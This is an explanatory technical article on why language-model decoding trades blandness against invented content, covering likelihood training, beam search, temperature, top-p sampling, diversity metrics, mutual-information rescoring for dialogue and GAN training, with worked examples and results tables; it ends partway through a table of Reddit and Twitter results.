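# Bland or invented: the trade-off in sampled text generation and why temperature does not remove it

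## How models are trained on text and how output is drawn from them

A language model is a program that gives a probability to every possible next word of a text. A chatbot uses such a model to pick a next word, adds it to the text and repeats. Picking only probable words tends to produce text so general that it would fit almost anywhere, while allowing less probable words produces more varied text, more of which is off-topic or false. Researchers encountered this trade-off in dialogue systems around 2015 and were still measuring it in chat models in 2026.

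Take the prompt "Saturn's largest moon" and three continuations:

- is a fascinating place that scientists still study today.
- is Titan, which Christiaan Huygens discovered in 1655.
- is Rhea, which Giovanni Cassini discovered in 1655.

The sentence about a fascinating place is generic, or bland, because it would still work with the Amazon in place of the moon. The Titan sentence is specific and true. The Rhea sentence is just as specific but false, because Rhea is Saturn's second-largest moon and Giovanni Cassini discovered it in 1672.

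*Informativeness* is how much context-specific information a text contains. The Titan and Rhea sentences contain plenty, and the generic one contains almost none. *Relevance* is whether the text is about the prompt, and all three sentences are. *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization* (Zhang, Galley and colleagues, 2018) separates the two with replies like "Sure" and "Yes", which are relevant but not very informative. *Factuality* is whether the claims are true, and the Rhea sentence fails only on this criterion.

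*Diversity* is how much outputs differ from one another, within a long text or across repeated attempts. A system that gives the Titan sentence a hundred times is informative, relevant and factual but has no diversity. Outputs can also vary in wording without being informative, as in Zhang and colleagues' examples "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and "I haven't the foggiest". Experiments often use fewer categories than these four. For instance, Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, sort their measures roughly into diversity and quality, so a low quality score can mean a dull sentence or a false one.

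### Training by next-token prediction

Models work with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, by what probability theory calls the chain rule:

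$$Q(x_1,\dots,x_m)=\prod_{t=1}^{m}Q(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $Q$ is the model's probability. There is no other practical way to write down such a distribution. Aboulalaâ (2026) calculates in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly $10^{470}$ possible texts of a hundred tokens. To score any one of them, the model needs only a hundred lists of 50,000 probabilities.

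Developers fit the network by *maximum-likelihood training*, adjusting its parameters so that it gives the training text as high a probability as possible. They do this by minimising the average of $-\log Q(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ over the tokens of that text. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total, and a token given 0.01 adds 4.6. This term grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

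Minimising this loss amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. Write $P$ for the distribution of the text that people wrote. The *forward* KL divergence, from data to model, is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}=-\sum_x P(x)\log Q(x)-H(P)$$

The first term on the right is the training loss. The second, $H(P)$, is the entropy of the data, which measures how varied the data are. Changing the model does not affect $H(P)$, so any change to the model that lowers the loss lowers the divergence by the same amount.

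The direction of the divergence matters because the sum weights each text by how often people write it. Suppose that of every ten people who continue "The tea is", eight write "hot" and two write "cold". The table gives the divergence in both directions for three possible models.

| Model's probability for "hot" / "cold" / all other words | Forward KL (data to model) | Reverse KL (model to data) |
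|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.999 / 0.001 / 0 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 / 0.15 / 0.25 | 0.29 | infinite |

Forward KL penalizes a model that hardly ever writes "cold" three times as much as a model that puts a quarter of its probability on words nobody wrote. Reverse KL, which averages over what the model writes, penalizes the second model more. Forward KL still penalizes probability outside the data indirectly. Probabilities add up to 1, so whatever goes to nonsense is missing from "hot" and "cold", which gives the second model its penalty of 0.29. Aboulalaâ therefore slightly overstates the point in saying that the forward objective attaches zero penalty to probability outside the data. *Stability as a Liability* (2026) says more cautiously that training imposes no *direct* constraint there.

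A model reaches a divergence of zero only if it matches the data exactly. Sampling words from such a model in proportion to their probabilities produces "hot" eight times in ten and "cold" twice. The same holds for whole texts, so the model's output would be as varied as what people write. Maximum-likelihood training therefore does not make output bland by itself. Output becomes bland when a system searches for the most probable text, because a reply like "I don't know" fits so many messages that it is more probable than any one specific answer.

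A model that matched its training text perfectly would also reproduce people's mistakes at the rate they occur there. If one writer in fifty names Rhea as Saturn's largest moon, one output in fifty will too. Aboulalaâ writes of the training objective that "no term in its objective refers to the world". A high probability therefore means that a phrase is typical of the corpus, not necessarily that it is true.

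Real models also miss the target in a particular way. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe a trained model as a mixture:

$$Q=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)U$$

where $U$ is close to uniform over the vocabulary and $\lambda$ is near 1. They call the assumption idealized, but there is a reason behind it. Developers often pass over the training text only once, so each update meets text that is new to the model, and a little probability on every word is cheap insurance against the unlimited charge for a surprise. The price is a long tail of unlikely tokens, from which random drawing will sooner or later take a word that makes no sense.

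Chat models then go through *post-training* on instructions, human preferences or rewards, which moves their probabilities away from those of the corpus. The match between model and data described above applies to the model before post-training.

### Decoding

*Decoding* is the procedure that turns the word-by-word probabilities into a text. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable token at every step:

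$$x_t=\arg\max_v\,Q(v\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, involves no randomness, but it does not always find the most probable text. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the most probable next token has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a pair with probability 0.30, although the best pair starting with B has probability 0.36.

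*Beam search* reduces this short-sightedness. It keeps the $k$ most probable partial texts, extends each by every token in the vocabulary, and again keeps the best $k$ by total log-probability,

$$\sum_{t}\log Q(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

With $k=2$, beam search finds the better pair in the example, but it is not guaranteed to find the most probable text overall. It suits tasks such as translation, where the input largely determines the output. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) calls these tasks directed generation and contrasts them with open-ended generation, such as continuing a story, where many outputs are acceptable. According to Aboulalaâ, beam search had disappeared by 2026 from conversational systems, which sample instead.

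*Plain sampling* draws each token at random with exactly the model's probability:

$$x_t\sim Q(\cdot\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

To sample a token, a program can divide a line of length 1 into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability, then pick a point on the line uniformly at random and output the token whose piece contains it. By the chain rule, repeating this for each successive token yields an exact draw from the model's distribution over whole texts. Sampling therefore differs greatly from greedy decoding with some noise added. Even if the top token had probability 0.8 at every one of twenty steps, sampling would produce the greedy text only about once in 87 attempts.

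The remaining methods alter the probabilities before the dart flies. *Temperature*, a positive number $T$, raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales:

$$Q_T(v)=\frac{Q(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u Q(u)^{1/T}}$$

Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. At $T=0.5$ the exponent is 2, so the squares are 0.64 and 0.04, and dividing by their sum gives 0.94 and 0.06. At $T=2$ the formula takes square roots, giving 0.67 and 0.33 after the same division. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Temperatures near zero approach greedy decoding, and very high ones make all tokens nearly equally likely. At every setting, the tokens keep the same order by probability, and no probability drops to exactly zero.

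The arithmetic is the same whatever the tokens mean. If they are "hot" and "cold", both acceptable, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces variety without improving accuracy. If they are "Titan" and "Rhea", and "Titan" is correct, it cuts the error rate from 20% to 6%. But if the model gave "Rhea" the 0.8 instead, the same setting would raise the error rate from 80% to 94%. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that temperature affects how decoding explores the distribution but does not change what the model has learned.

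*Cutoff rules* remove low-ranked tokens altogether. All of them fit one formula, which Hewitt and colleagues write in terms of a set $A$ of allowed tokens:

$$Q'(v)=\begin{cases}Q(v)/Z & \text{if } v\in A\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad Z=\sum_{u\in A}Q(u)$$

In *top-k* sampling, $A$ holds the $k$ most probable tokens. In *top-p* or *nucleus* sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, $A$ is the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$:

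$$\sum_{v\in A}Q(v)\ge p$$

If five tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, top-k with $k=2$ keeps the two most likely and rescales their probabilities to 0.71 and 0.29. Top-p with $p=0.8$ keeps the top three and rescales them to 0.59, 0.24 and 0.18.

A fixed $k$ works poorly because the number of reasonable next words varies so much. After "The capital of France is" there is only one, so any $k$ above 1 lets in bad candidates, but after "The story begins with" there may be hundreds, and a small $k$ excludes most of them. Top-p adapts the number of candidates to the context, and Holtzman and colleagues report that it ranges from one token to about a thousand. Top-p can also cut too much. For a document that starts with "Donald", the 2019 model GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 excludes every other continuation, as Hewitt and colleagues point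 out.

Systems often combine these methods, by convention with temperature first and the cutoffs after it, and the order can change the output. For example, if two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, applying $T=0.5$ raises the first to 0.94. Top-p at 0.9 then keeps only that token, so the output is the same as under greedy decoding. If top-p is applied first, it keeps both tokens, and the less likely one is still sampled 6% of the time after temperature is applied.

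### Measuring diversity

Most measures of diversity count n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, used what is now the most common one, *distinct-n*:

$$\text{distinct-}n=\frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

It has known weaknesses. Words recur as a text gets longer, so the score falls with length, and *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) proposes a correction for this. It also ignores how evenly the n-grams occur. Zhang and colleagues compare a text of fifty A's and fifty B's with a text of one A and ninety-nine B's. Distinct-1 is 0.02 for both. Their remedy is the *entropy* of the n-grams,

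$$-\sum_w f(w)\log f(w)$$

where $f(w)$ is the share of all n-grams that are $w$. It comes to 0.69 for the even text and 0.06 for the lopsided one.

*Self-BLEU*, from Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, compares outputs with each other. BLEU is a score for n-gram overlap between a sentence and one or more reference sentences, originally for judging translations. Self-BLEU scores each output with all the others as its references and takes the average:

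$$\text{Self-BLEU}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{BLEU}\big(y_i,\{y_j\}_{j\ne i}\big)$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_N$ are the outputs. A *higher* value means *less* diversity. Both distinct-n and Self-BLEU are still in use: *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) applies them to ten outputs per prompt.

The prediction about plain sampling can be tested with results from *Decoding Decoded*, in which Garces Arias, Li and colleagues (2024) had seven open models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3.1 8B, continue news, Wikipedia and fiction passages by 256 tokens. They measured diversity as the product of distinct-2, distinct-3 and distinct-4, on a scale up to 100. They measured predictability as the average log-probability per token under a separate language model, where values nearer zero mean more predictable text.

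| Source of the text | Diversity | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 50 beams | 6.17 | −0.55 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 10.56 | −0.76 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 34.88 | −1.20 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 66.07 | −1.70 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 88.38 | −2.48 |
| Temperature 1 (plain sampling) | 93.27 | −3.07 |
| Human writers | 93.28 | −2.74 |

Plain sampling matches human text almost exactly in n-gram repetition, as the theory of maximum-likelihood training would suggest, but only on average over models and datasets. Sampled text was still less predictable than human text, as measured by log-probability, which is what a tail of unlikely tokens would produce.

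None of these measures can detect a false statement. None of the three continuations about Saturn's moon repeats a word, so distinct-1 is 1.0 for all of them. Entropy over single words is 2.08 for both the Titan and the Rhea sentences, and highest, at 2.20, for the generic one, which is a word longer. The measures don't capture relevance either, as *Diversifying Question Generation over Knowledge Base via External Natural Questions* (2023) objects. Across repeated attempts, invented answers can even improve the scores. A system that names ten different moons in ten outputs, nine of them wrong, does better on Self-BLEU than one that names Titan every time.

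## Dialogue models that answered "I don't know"

In 2015, Li and colleagues trained a dialogue model on OpenSubtitles, a collection of 60 to 70 million lines of film dialogue. The collection does not show who speaks each line, so they treated every line as a reply to the one before. Their model was a sequence-to-sequence network, a design from machine translation in which one part processes the message and another generates the reply token by token. They used a beam search with 200 beams to look for the most probable reply. The top-ranked reply was "I don't know" for "What are you doing?", "What is your name?" and "How old are you?" Candidates such as "My name is Robert" and "Twenty-five" ranked much lower.

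Only 0.45% of the training sentences contain the phrase "I don't know". In the model's replies to film dialogue, four strings made up 32% of the output: "Oh my god", "I don't think that is a good idea", "I don't know", and a longer version of the last one ending in "what you are talking about". The first percentage covers one phrase and the second covers four strings, but the gap is far too large for the model to be merely repeating these phrases as often as film characters do.

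### Why a stock reply wins

Suppose the message is "What are you doing tonight?" People might mention a film, dinner, homework or a cousin's wedding, and they can word each plan in many ways, so the probability is split among many replies. "I don't know" suits this message about as well as it suits thousands of others, and it has few variants, so its probability is concentrated in a few wordings.

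Let $p(T\mid S)$ be the probability of a reply $T$ (the target) given a message $S$ (the source). Suppose it is 0.02 for "I don't know" and 0.001 for each of 500 specific replies. The specific replies have a total probability of 0.5, 25 times that of "I don't know". But a search for the single most probable reply would still choose "I don't know", because it is 20 times as probable as any one of them. Sampling from the same probabilities would give a specific reply half the time and "I don't know" once in fifty attempts.

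Translation rarely has this problem. *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) compares translation with dialogue using the sentence "I would add Metropolis to the list." The replies include praise for the film, a comment on its director and a question about whether it is based on a book. The two French translations differ only in how they render "I would add". With so few good translations, each one keeps a large share of the probability, and no stock phrase is more probable.

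### The mutual-information score

Li and colleagues wanted to mark down replies that are probable whatever the message. They used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a message and a reply occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

$$\log\frac{p(S,T)}{p(S)\,p(T)}=\log\frac{p(T\mid S)}{p(T)}=\log p(T\mid S)-\log p(T)$$

Here $p(T)$ is the probability of the reply when the message is unknown. A weight $\lambda$ controls how much this term counts, so the system looks for

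$$\hat T=\arg\max_T\{\log p(T\mid S)-\lambda\log p(T)\}$$

To rescore the example, let $p(T)$ be 0.0045 for "I don't know", borrowing the 0.45% from the subtitles, and 0.000001 for a specific reply.

| Reply | $p(T\mid S)$ | $p(T)$ | Score, $\lambda=0$ | Score, $\lambda=0.5$ | Score, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.02 | 0.0045 | −3.91 | −1.21 | 1.49 |
| A specific reply | 0.001 | 0.000001 | −6.91 | 0.00 | 6.91 |

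At $\lambda=0$ the score is the ordinary log-probability, and the generic reply scores higher. The specific reply scores higher once $\lambda$ passes about 0.36, and its lead is large at 0.5.

Bayes' theorem gives the same score in another form. Since $\log p(T)=\log p(T\mid S)+\log p(S)-\log p(S\mid T)$,

$$\log p(T\mid S)-\lambda\log p(T)=(1-\lambda)\log p(T\mid S)+\lambda\log p(S\mid T)-\lambda\log p(S)$$

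The last term is the same for every reply to a given message, so the search can ignore it. The remaining terms combine, with weights, how probable the reply is given the message and how probable the message is given the reply. In the example, the specific reply makes the message 1,000 times as probable as it was before, while "I don't know" makes it only 4.4 times as probable. Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020), in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, argue that the score therefore measures relevance, despite the word "diversity" in the title of Li and colleagues' paper. They have a point, since the formula doesn't compare outputs with one another.

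### Two versions and their results

The two forms of the score are mathematically equivalent but lead to different programs. Li and colleagues' "MMI-antiLM" subtracts the $p(T)$ term during the beam search. This can damage the grammar, because a garbled sentence also has a very low $p(T)$. For example, a garbled reply with $p(T\mid S)=10^{-9}$ and $p(T)=10^{-14}$ scores 11.5 at $\lambda=1$ and ranks above the specific reply in the table. At $\lambda=0.5$ it scores −4.6 and ranks below it, so a smaller weight should prevent the problem. In practice, ungrammatical text still appeared, mostly late in long sentences. Li and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest of the reply. Some odd replies remained, such as "I know him as much" in response to "This has nothing to do with him".

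Their "MMI-bidi" uses $p(S\mid T)$, which a program can compute only once the reply is complete, so an ordinary beam search first produces a list of candidates, and a second model, trained to predict messages from replies, helps to reorder them. The candidates are generally grammatical, but reordering achieves little if all of them are bland. Both versions use models trained by ordinary maximum likelihood and apply the new score only when choosing a reply. Zhang and colleagues later added a mutual-information term to the training itself.

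The table compares both versions with ordinary decoding, using BLEU against replies that people or scriptwriters wrote and distinct-n across all the replies.

| Test messages | Method | BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Beam search, 200 beams | 4.31 | 0.023 | 0.107 |
| Twitter | Greedy decoding | 4.51 | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| Twitter | MMI-antiLM | 4.86 | 0.033 | 0.175 |
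| Twitter | MMI-bidi | 5.22 | 0.051 | 0.270 |
| Film scripts | Beam search | 1.28 | 0.0056 | 0.0136 |
| Film scripts | MMI-antiLM | 1.74 | 0.0184 | 0.066 |
| Film scripts | MMI-bidi | 1.44 | 0.0103 | 0.0303 |

Reordering worked better on Twitter and the direct penalty worked better on film scripts, where the candidate lists were blander to begin with.

Li and colleagues also had people compare replies to 1,000 Twitter messages, with five judges for each pair. MMI-bidi beat beam search by an average margin of 0.11 and greedy decoding by 0.08. The judges were told to prefer the more specific reply, so this is good evidence that MMI-bidi's replies were more specific but weaker evidence that they were better. In a separate rating of overall quality, MMI-bidi averaged 3.84 out of 5, but no other system was rated. An older phrase-based translation system had a higher distinct-2 score (0.351) but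 lost to MMI-bidi by 0.29, so varied wording alone was not enough for judges to prefer a system's replies.

### Does likelihood training cause blandness?

Li and colleagues suspected that the training objective caused the bland replies. So did Wu and colleagues, who show that the probability of any one reply must shrink as the number of acceptable replies grows. But this result explains only why the single most probable reply is a poor choice. The claim that maximum-likelihood training makes models bland does not separate the effects of the search, the data and the context.

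*Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models* (Serban, Sordoni and colleagues, 2015) gives the clearest evidence about the effect of the search. With beam search, most replies from a model of film dialogue were generic, such as "I don't know" or "I'm sorry". With random sampling, the problem disappeared, and the replies contained many topic-specific words and often seemed to stay on topic. Serban and colleagues give no counts for this, but both sets of replies came from models with the same training, so training alone cannot explain the difference. The Twitter results also suggest that the search matters, because greedy decoding scored higher on all three measures than a search with 200 beams, even though it is a cruder search. Li and colleagues dismissed sampling in a footnote as adding noise to an inadequate objective, which undersells it given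 the samples Serban and colleagues obtained.

A better model would not fix the problem with searching for the most probable output. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a scientific paper with $2^{100}$ equally good possible abstracts, and training data in which one of ten useless strings occasionally replaces an abstract. Each good abstract is so improbable that a useless string becomes the most probable output even if this replacement happens once in a trillion examples. A perfectly trained model would reproduce that ranking, though sampling from it would almost never produce a useless string. Yoshida and colleagues also computed the exact most probable output of LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, for 1,000 instructions. The output was empty for 70.7% of the instructions, and most of the others were questions with a single factual answer. Search can still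 work if something rules out the degenerate outputs. When they fixed the output length in a translation model, the most probable output was nearly always fluent as long as the length allowed a full sentence.

Generic data make the stock reply stronger. Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, measured how many different messages each reply follows:

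$$H(T)=-\sum_i p(S_i\mid T)\log_2 p(S_i\mid T)$$

A reply that always follows the same message has an entropy of 0, and one that follows two messages equally often has an entropy of 1. Deleting every pair whose reply scored above 1 removed 7% of DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations for learners of English. A model trained without those pairs gave longer replies (10.9 words against 8.6) with rarer words, although distinct-1 fell slightly. *Diversifying Neural Dialogue Generation via Negative Distillation* (2022) instead trains a model on the half of the data with the highest entropy by the same measure, producing a deliberately generic model that a second model learns to avoid imitating.

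Removing generic training data only partly solves the problem. Khayrallah and Sedoc found that a DailyDialog model gave "I don't know" a higher score per token than the actual reply in its own training data 71.5% of the time, and still did so 62.1% of the time after Csaky and colleagues' filtering. Tuning the training settings on the unfiltered data brought the rate below 5%, so poor fitting was also part of the problem. Yet people rated the tuned model's replies only 2.7 out of 5 for interest, compared with 2.6 before tuning and 4.0 for human replies. With both filtering and tuning, interest rose to 3.3, but coherence was only 3.1, compared with 3.8 for the tuned model with unfiltered data.

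The effect of thin context is the hardest to isolate, because researchers cannot make the context of a real conversation determine the reply. In *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017) instead made translation more like conversation. They shuffled some of the German sentences in a set of 5.8 million English–German pairs, so that the English side no longer determined the German one. They kept the network and its settings the same.

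| Share of pairs shuffled | Output length, as % of human translations | Entropy of output words |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9 | 9.98 |
| 25% | 97.9 | 9.81 |
| 50% | 96.6 | 9.66 |
| 75% | 92.6 | 9.39 |
| 100% | 74.0 | 4.46 |

The output became shorter and less varied, as in dialogue, but most of the change came only when no correct pairs were left. The mechanism from the worked example would explain this. With a quarter of the pairs intact, a correct translation can keep a sizeable share of the probability while each of the millions of wrong sentences gets almost none, so the search still finds the correct translation. Once no correct pairs are left, only sentences that are common everywhere are much more probable than the rest.

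Sampling from the fully shuffled model would have produced varied German sentences unrelated to the English input. When the input provides little information about what should come next, search gives bland output and sampling gives irrelevant output. More context, such as earlier turns of the conversation or a source document, reduces both problems by narrowing the range of plausible replies.

### Function words and content words

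Even with the mutual-information score, the models' replies contained less content than human ones. *Generating More Interesting Responses in Neural Conversation Models with Distributional Constraints* (Baheti, Ritter and colleagues, 2018) reports that stop words (common function words such as "the" and "you") and punctuation made up 70.66% of human replies to 1,000 lines of film dialogue, but 84.91% of replies from the paper's own version of MMI-bidi. Function words fit almost any sentence, so they tend to be more probable than content words at each step, and the reordering can only choose among the resulting candidates.

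Their remedy changes the search itself, by adding two terms to the log-probability:

$$\log p(T\mid S)+\alpha\,\text{sim}_{\text{topic}}(S,T)+\beta\,\text{sim}_{\text{meaning}}(S,T)$$

The topic term compares the subjects of the message and the reply, using a statistical model that separates content words from function words. The meaning term compares averages of their word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words), giving common words less weight. Because both terms add up word by word, they can steer a beam search while the reply is still incomplete. Baheti and colleagues then reordered the candidate replies as in MMI-bidi.

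| Replies | Stop words | Judged plausible | Judged to add information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.66% | 56.7% | 63.6% |
| MMI-bidi, 200 beams | 84.91% | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| New terms and reordering, 200 beams | 72.25% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| New terms only, 10 beams | 72.04% | 35.4% | 54.7% |

The full system scored ten percentage points higher than MMI-bidi on content, and its loss of plausibility was too small to be statistically significant. In the last row, the new terms on their own, with a narrow beam, brought the same gain in content but lowered plausibility by ten points. Choosing from a long list of candidates recovered most of that loss. The result is a modest improvement on the trade-off, because it applies to short film replies and the judges found even the human replies plausible only 57% of the time.

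### Specific replies can still be false

In *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in*, Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen (2023) treat informativeness and truth as separate requirements of a good reply. The mutual-information score measures only informativeness. For "How old are you?", Li and colleagues' improved system offered "Twenty-eight", "Twenty-four", "Five", "15" and "Eight". These are all more specific than "I don't know", but a program has no age, so the bland answer was arguably the most accurate available.

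The score can even favour a false answer over a more probable true one. Suppose a model is asked to name Saturn's largest moon and gives "Titan" a probability of 0.004 and "Rhea" 0.002. The overall probability of the Titan sentence is $10^{-6}$, and that of the Rhea sentence is $10^{-7}$. At $\lambda=0.5$, Titan scores 1.39 and Rhea scores 1.84. Rhea scores higher because people mention it less often, which has no bearing on whether it is the right answer.

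Researchers were still using the same quantity in 2026. Guo, Huang and Kong (2026), in *PMIScore*, estimate it to measure how engaging a conversation is, and generic replies score near zero. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to justify a decoding rule that favours tokens whose probability rises when the most recent context is included. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Likelihood Trap*, raise the scores of tokens that are more likely given the current context than given an empty one, and also penalise repetition. In continuations of Wikipedia text by Qwen3-8B, an open model, their method raised distinct-2 under top-p sampling from 17.5% to 40.4%.

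Ding and colleagues also tested their method on factual questions, using Llama 3 8B Instruct. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, factuality rose by 0.4 to 3.8 percentage points under all nine sampling rules, though only one gain was individually statistically significant. Some gain is plausible because a score that favours specific answers helps when the main alternative to the right answer is vague. It doesn't help in this way when the alternative is an equally specific mistake, and Ding and colleagues warn that their method may still produce fluent but unsupported claims in open-ended generation.

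## Adversarial training compared with changing the temperature

Likelihood training only ever scores text that people wrote. *Adversarial training* also judges the model's own output. It pairs the text generator with a second network, the *discriminator*, which receives human and generated texts and estimates the probability that each one is human. Training adjusts the generator so that its texts get higher estimates, and it keeps adjusting the discriminator to separate the two sources. The pair is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a design that had worked well for images. The two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

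$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\log D_\phi(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q_\theta}[\log(1-D_\phi(x))]$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of human text, $Q_\theta$ is the generator's, and $D_\phi(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate for the text $x$. For any given generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x)=\frac{P(x)}{P(x)+Q_\theta(x)}$$

This formula shows why Zhang and colleagues expected adversarial training to reduce blandness. If people answer "I don't know" to 0.45% of messages and a model does so to 10% of them, the reply scores 0.04, and training pushes the generator away from it. A reply that people use more often than the model does scores above 0.5. Every text scores 0.5 only when the two distributions match, and the model's replies then vary as much as people's.

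Adversarial training and likelihood training would ideally both produce a model that matches the distribution of its training text, so samples from either perfect model would be equally varied. The argument for GANs was that they would help when models are imperfect. During likelihood training, a model predicts each token from the human-written text before it, but when it generates text it continues its own output, so one mistake can lead to others. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*, and many suspected that it caused incoherent samples. A GAN avoids it because the generator trains on its own output.

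### Getting a training signal through discrete tokens

A small change to an image generator's parameters slightly changes the pixels and therefore the discriminator's estimate, so calculus shows how to adjust the parameters to improve the generator. This method fails for text. If the probability of "hot" rises from 0.60 to 0.61, "hot" is still the most probable token, so the discriminator receives the same text and its estimate does not change.

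One workaround is the *policy gradient*, a method from reinforcement learning that treats the discriminator's estimate as a reward $R(x)$:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q_\theta}[R(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q_\theta}[R(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log Q_\theta(x)]$$

The generator samples some texts, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more probable. This requires no derivative of the discriminator, and the gradient estimate is correct on average but noisy for any one batch. The other workaround is a *soft approximation*, which passes the discriminator a weighted blend of all tokens instead of a single token. The blend changes smoothly, so gradients flow and are less noisy, but they are biased because real text contains no blends. Sharpening the blend until it is nearly a single token makes the gradient vanish again.

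The policy gradient also makes it possible to compare GANs directly with likelihood training. As de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) point out in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, setting the reward to $P(x)/Q_\theta(x)$ gives exactly the likelihood gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q_\theta}\!\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q_\theta(x)}\nabla_\theta\log Q_\theta(x)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\nabla_\theta\log Q_\theta(x)]$$

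That reward grows without limit for texts to which the model gives far too little probability, whereas the discriminator's estimate never exceeds 1. The difference is large in the earlier example, where people continue "The tea is" with "hot" eight times in ten and "cold" twice. The table gives the push on the faulty word's score before the softmax. The calculation assumes a perfect discriminator whose estimate serves as the reward, and it treats all other words as a single token.

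| Model's probability for "hot" / "cold" / all other words | Fault | Push from likelihood training | Push from adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 / 0.001 / 0 | "cold" is too rare | +0.199 | +0.00055 |
| 0.6 / 0.15 / 0.25 | other words are too common | −0.250 | −0.107 |

Compared with likelihood training, adversarial training pushes a little under half as hard to remove words that nobody writes, but only about 1/360 as hard to bring back "cold". The signal is also erratic, because only 6% of 64-sample batches from the first model would contain "cold". If noise in training makes an acceptable output rare, adversarial training does little to restore it. This loss of variety, called *mode collapse*, is common in GANs.

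### More varied replies on Reddit and Twitter

Zhang and colleagues trained dialogue models on 2 million message–reply pairs from Reddit and 7 million from Twitter. Their generator takes the most probable word at each step, so all its randomness comes from a vector of random numbers added to its representation of the message. A soft approximation of this word choice lets the gradient pass from the discriminator back to the generator. The discriminator compares vectors for the message and the reply, so its score depends on both whether the reply looks human and whether it fits the message. They started from networks pretrained to maximise likelihood and kept a small likelihood term to stabilise training.

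Their full method, adversarial information maximization (AIM), adds a term for informativeness. A backward model $q$ predicts the message $S$ from the generated reply $T$, and the generator gains when that prediction is good:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log q(S\mid T)],\qquad \lambda=0.1$$

This applies the idea behind Li and colleagues' decoding score during training. The backward model can also become bland and predict the same common message for every reply, so a "dual" version trains both the forward and backward models adversarially.

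| Data | System | BLEU | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Entropy of 4-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Likelihood | 1.85 | 0.040 | 0.153 | 6.807 |
| Reddit | Adversarial | 1.83 | 0.052 | 0.199 | 7.864 |
| Reddit | AIM | 2.04 | 0.050 | 0.205 | 8.014 |
| Reddit | Dual AIM | 1.93 | 0.054 | 0.220 | 8.128 |
| Reddit | MMI-bidi | 1.87 | 0.046 | 0.127 | 7.142 |
| Reddit | Human | – | 0.129 | 0.616 | 9.566 |
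| Twitter | Likelihood | 0.64 | 0.020 | 0.084 | 6.427 |
| Twitter | Adversarial | 0.62 | 0.028 | 0.102 | 6.631 |
| Twitter | AIM | 0.85 | 0.030 | 0.092 | 7.245 |
| Twitter | Dual AIM | 0.81 | 0.032 | 0.137 | 7.907 |
| Twitter | MMI-bidi | 0.80 | 0.028 | 0.105 | 7.156 |

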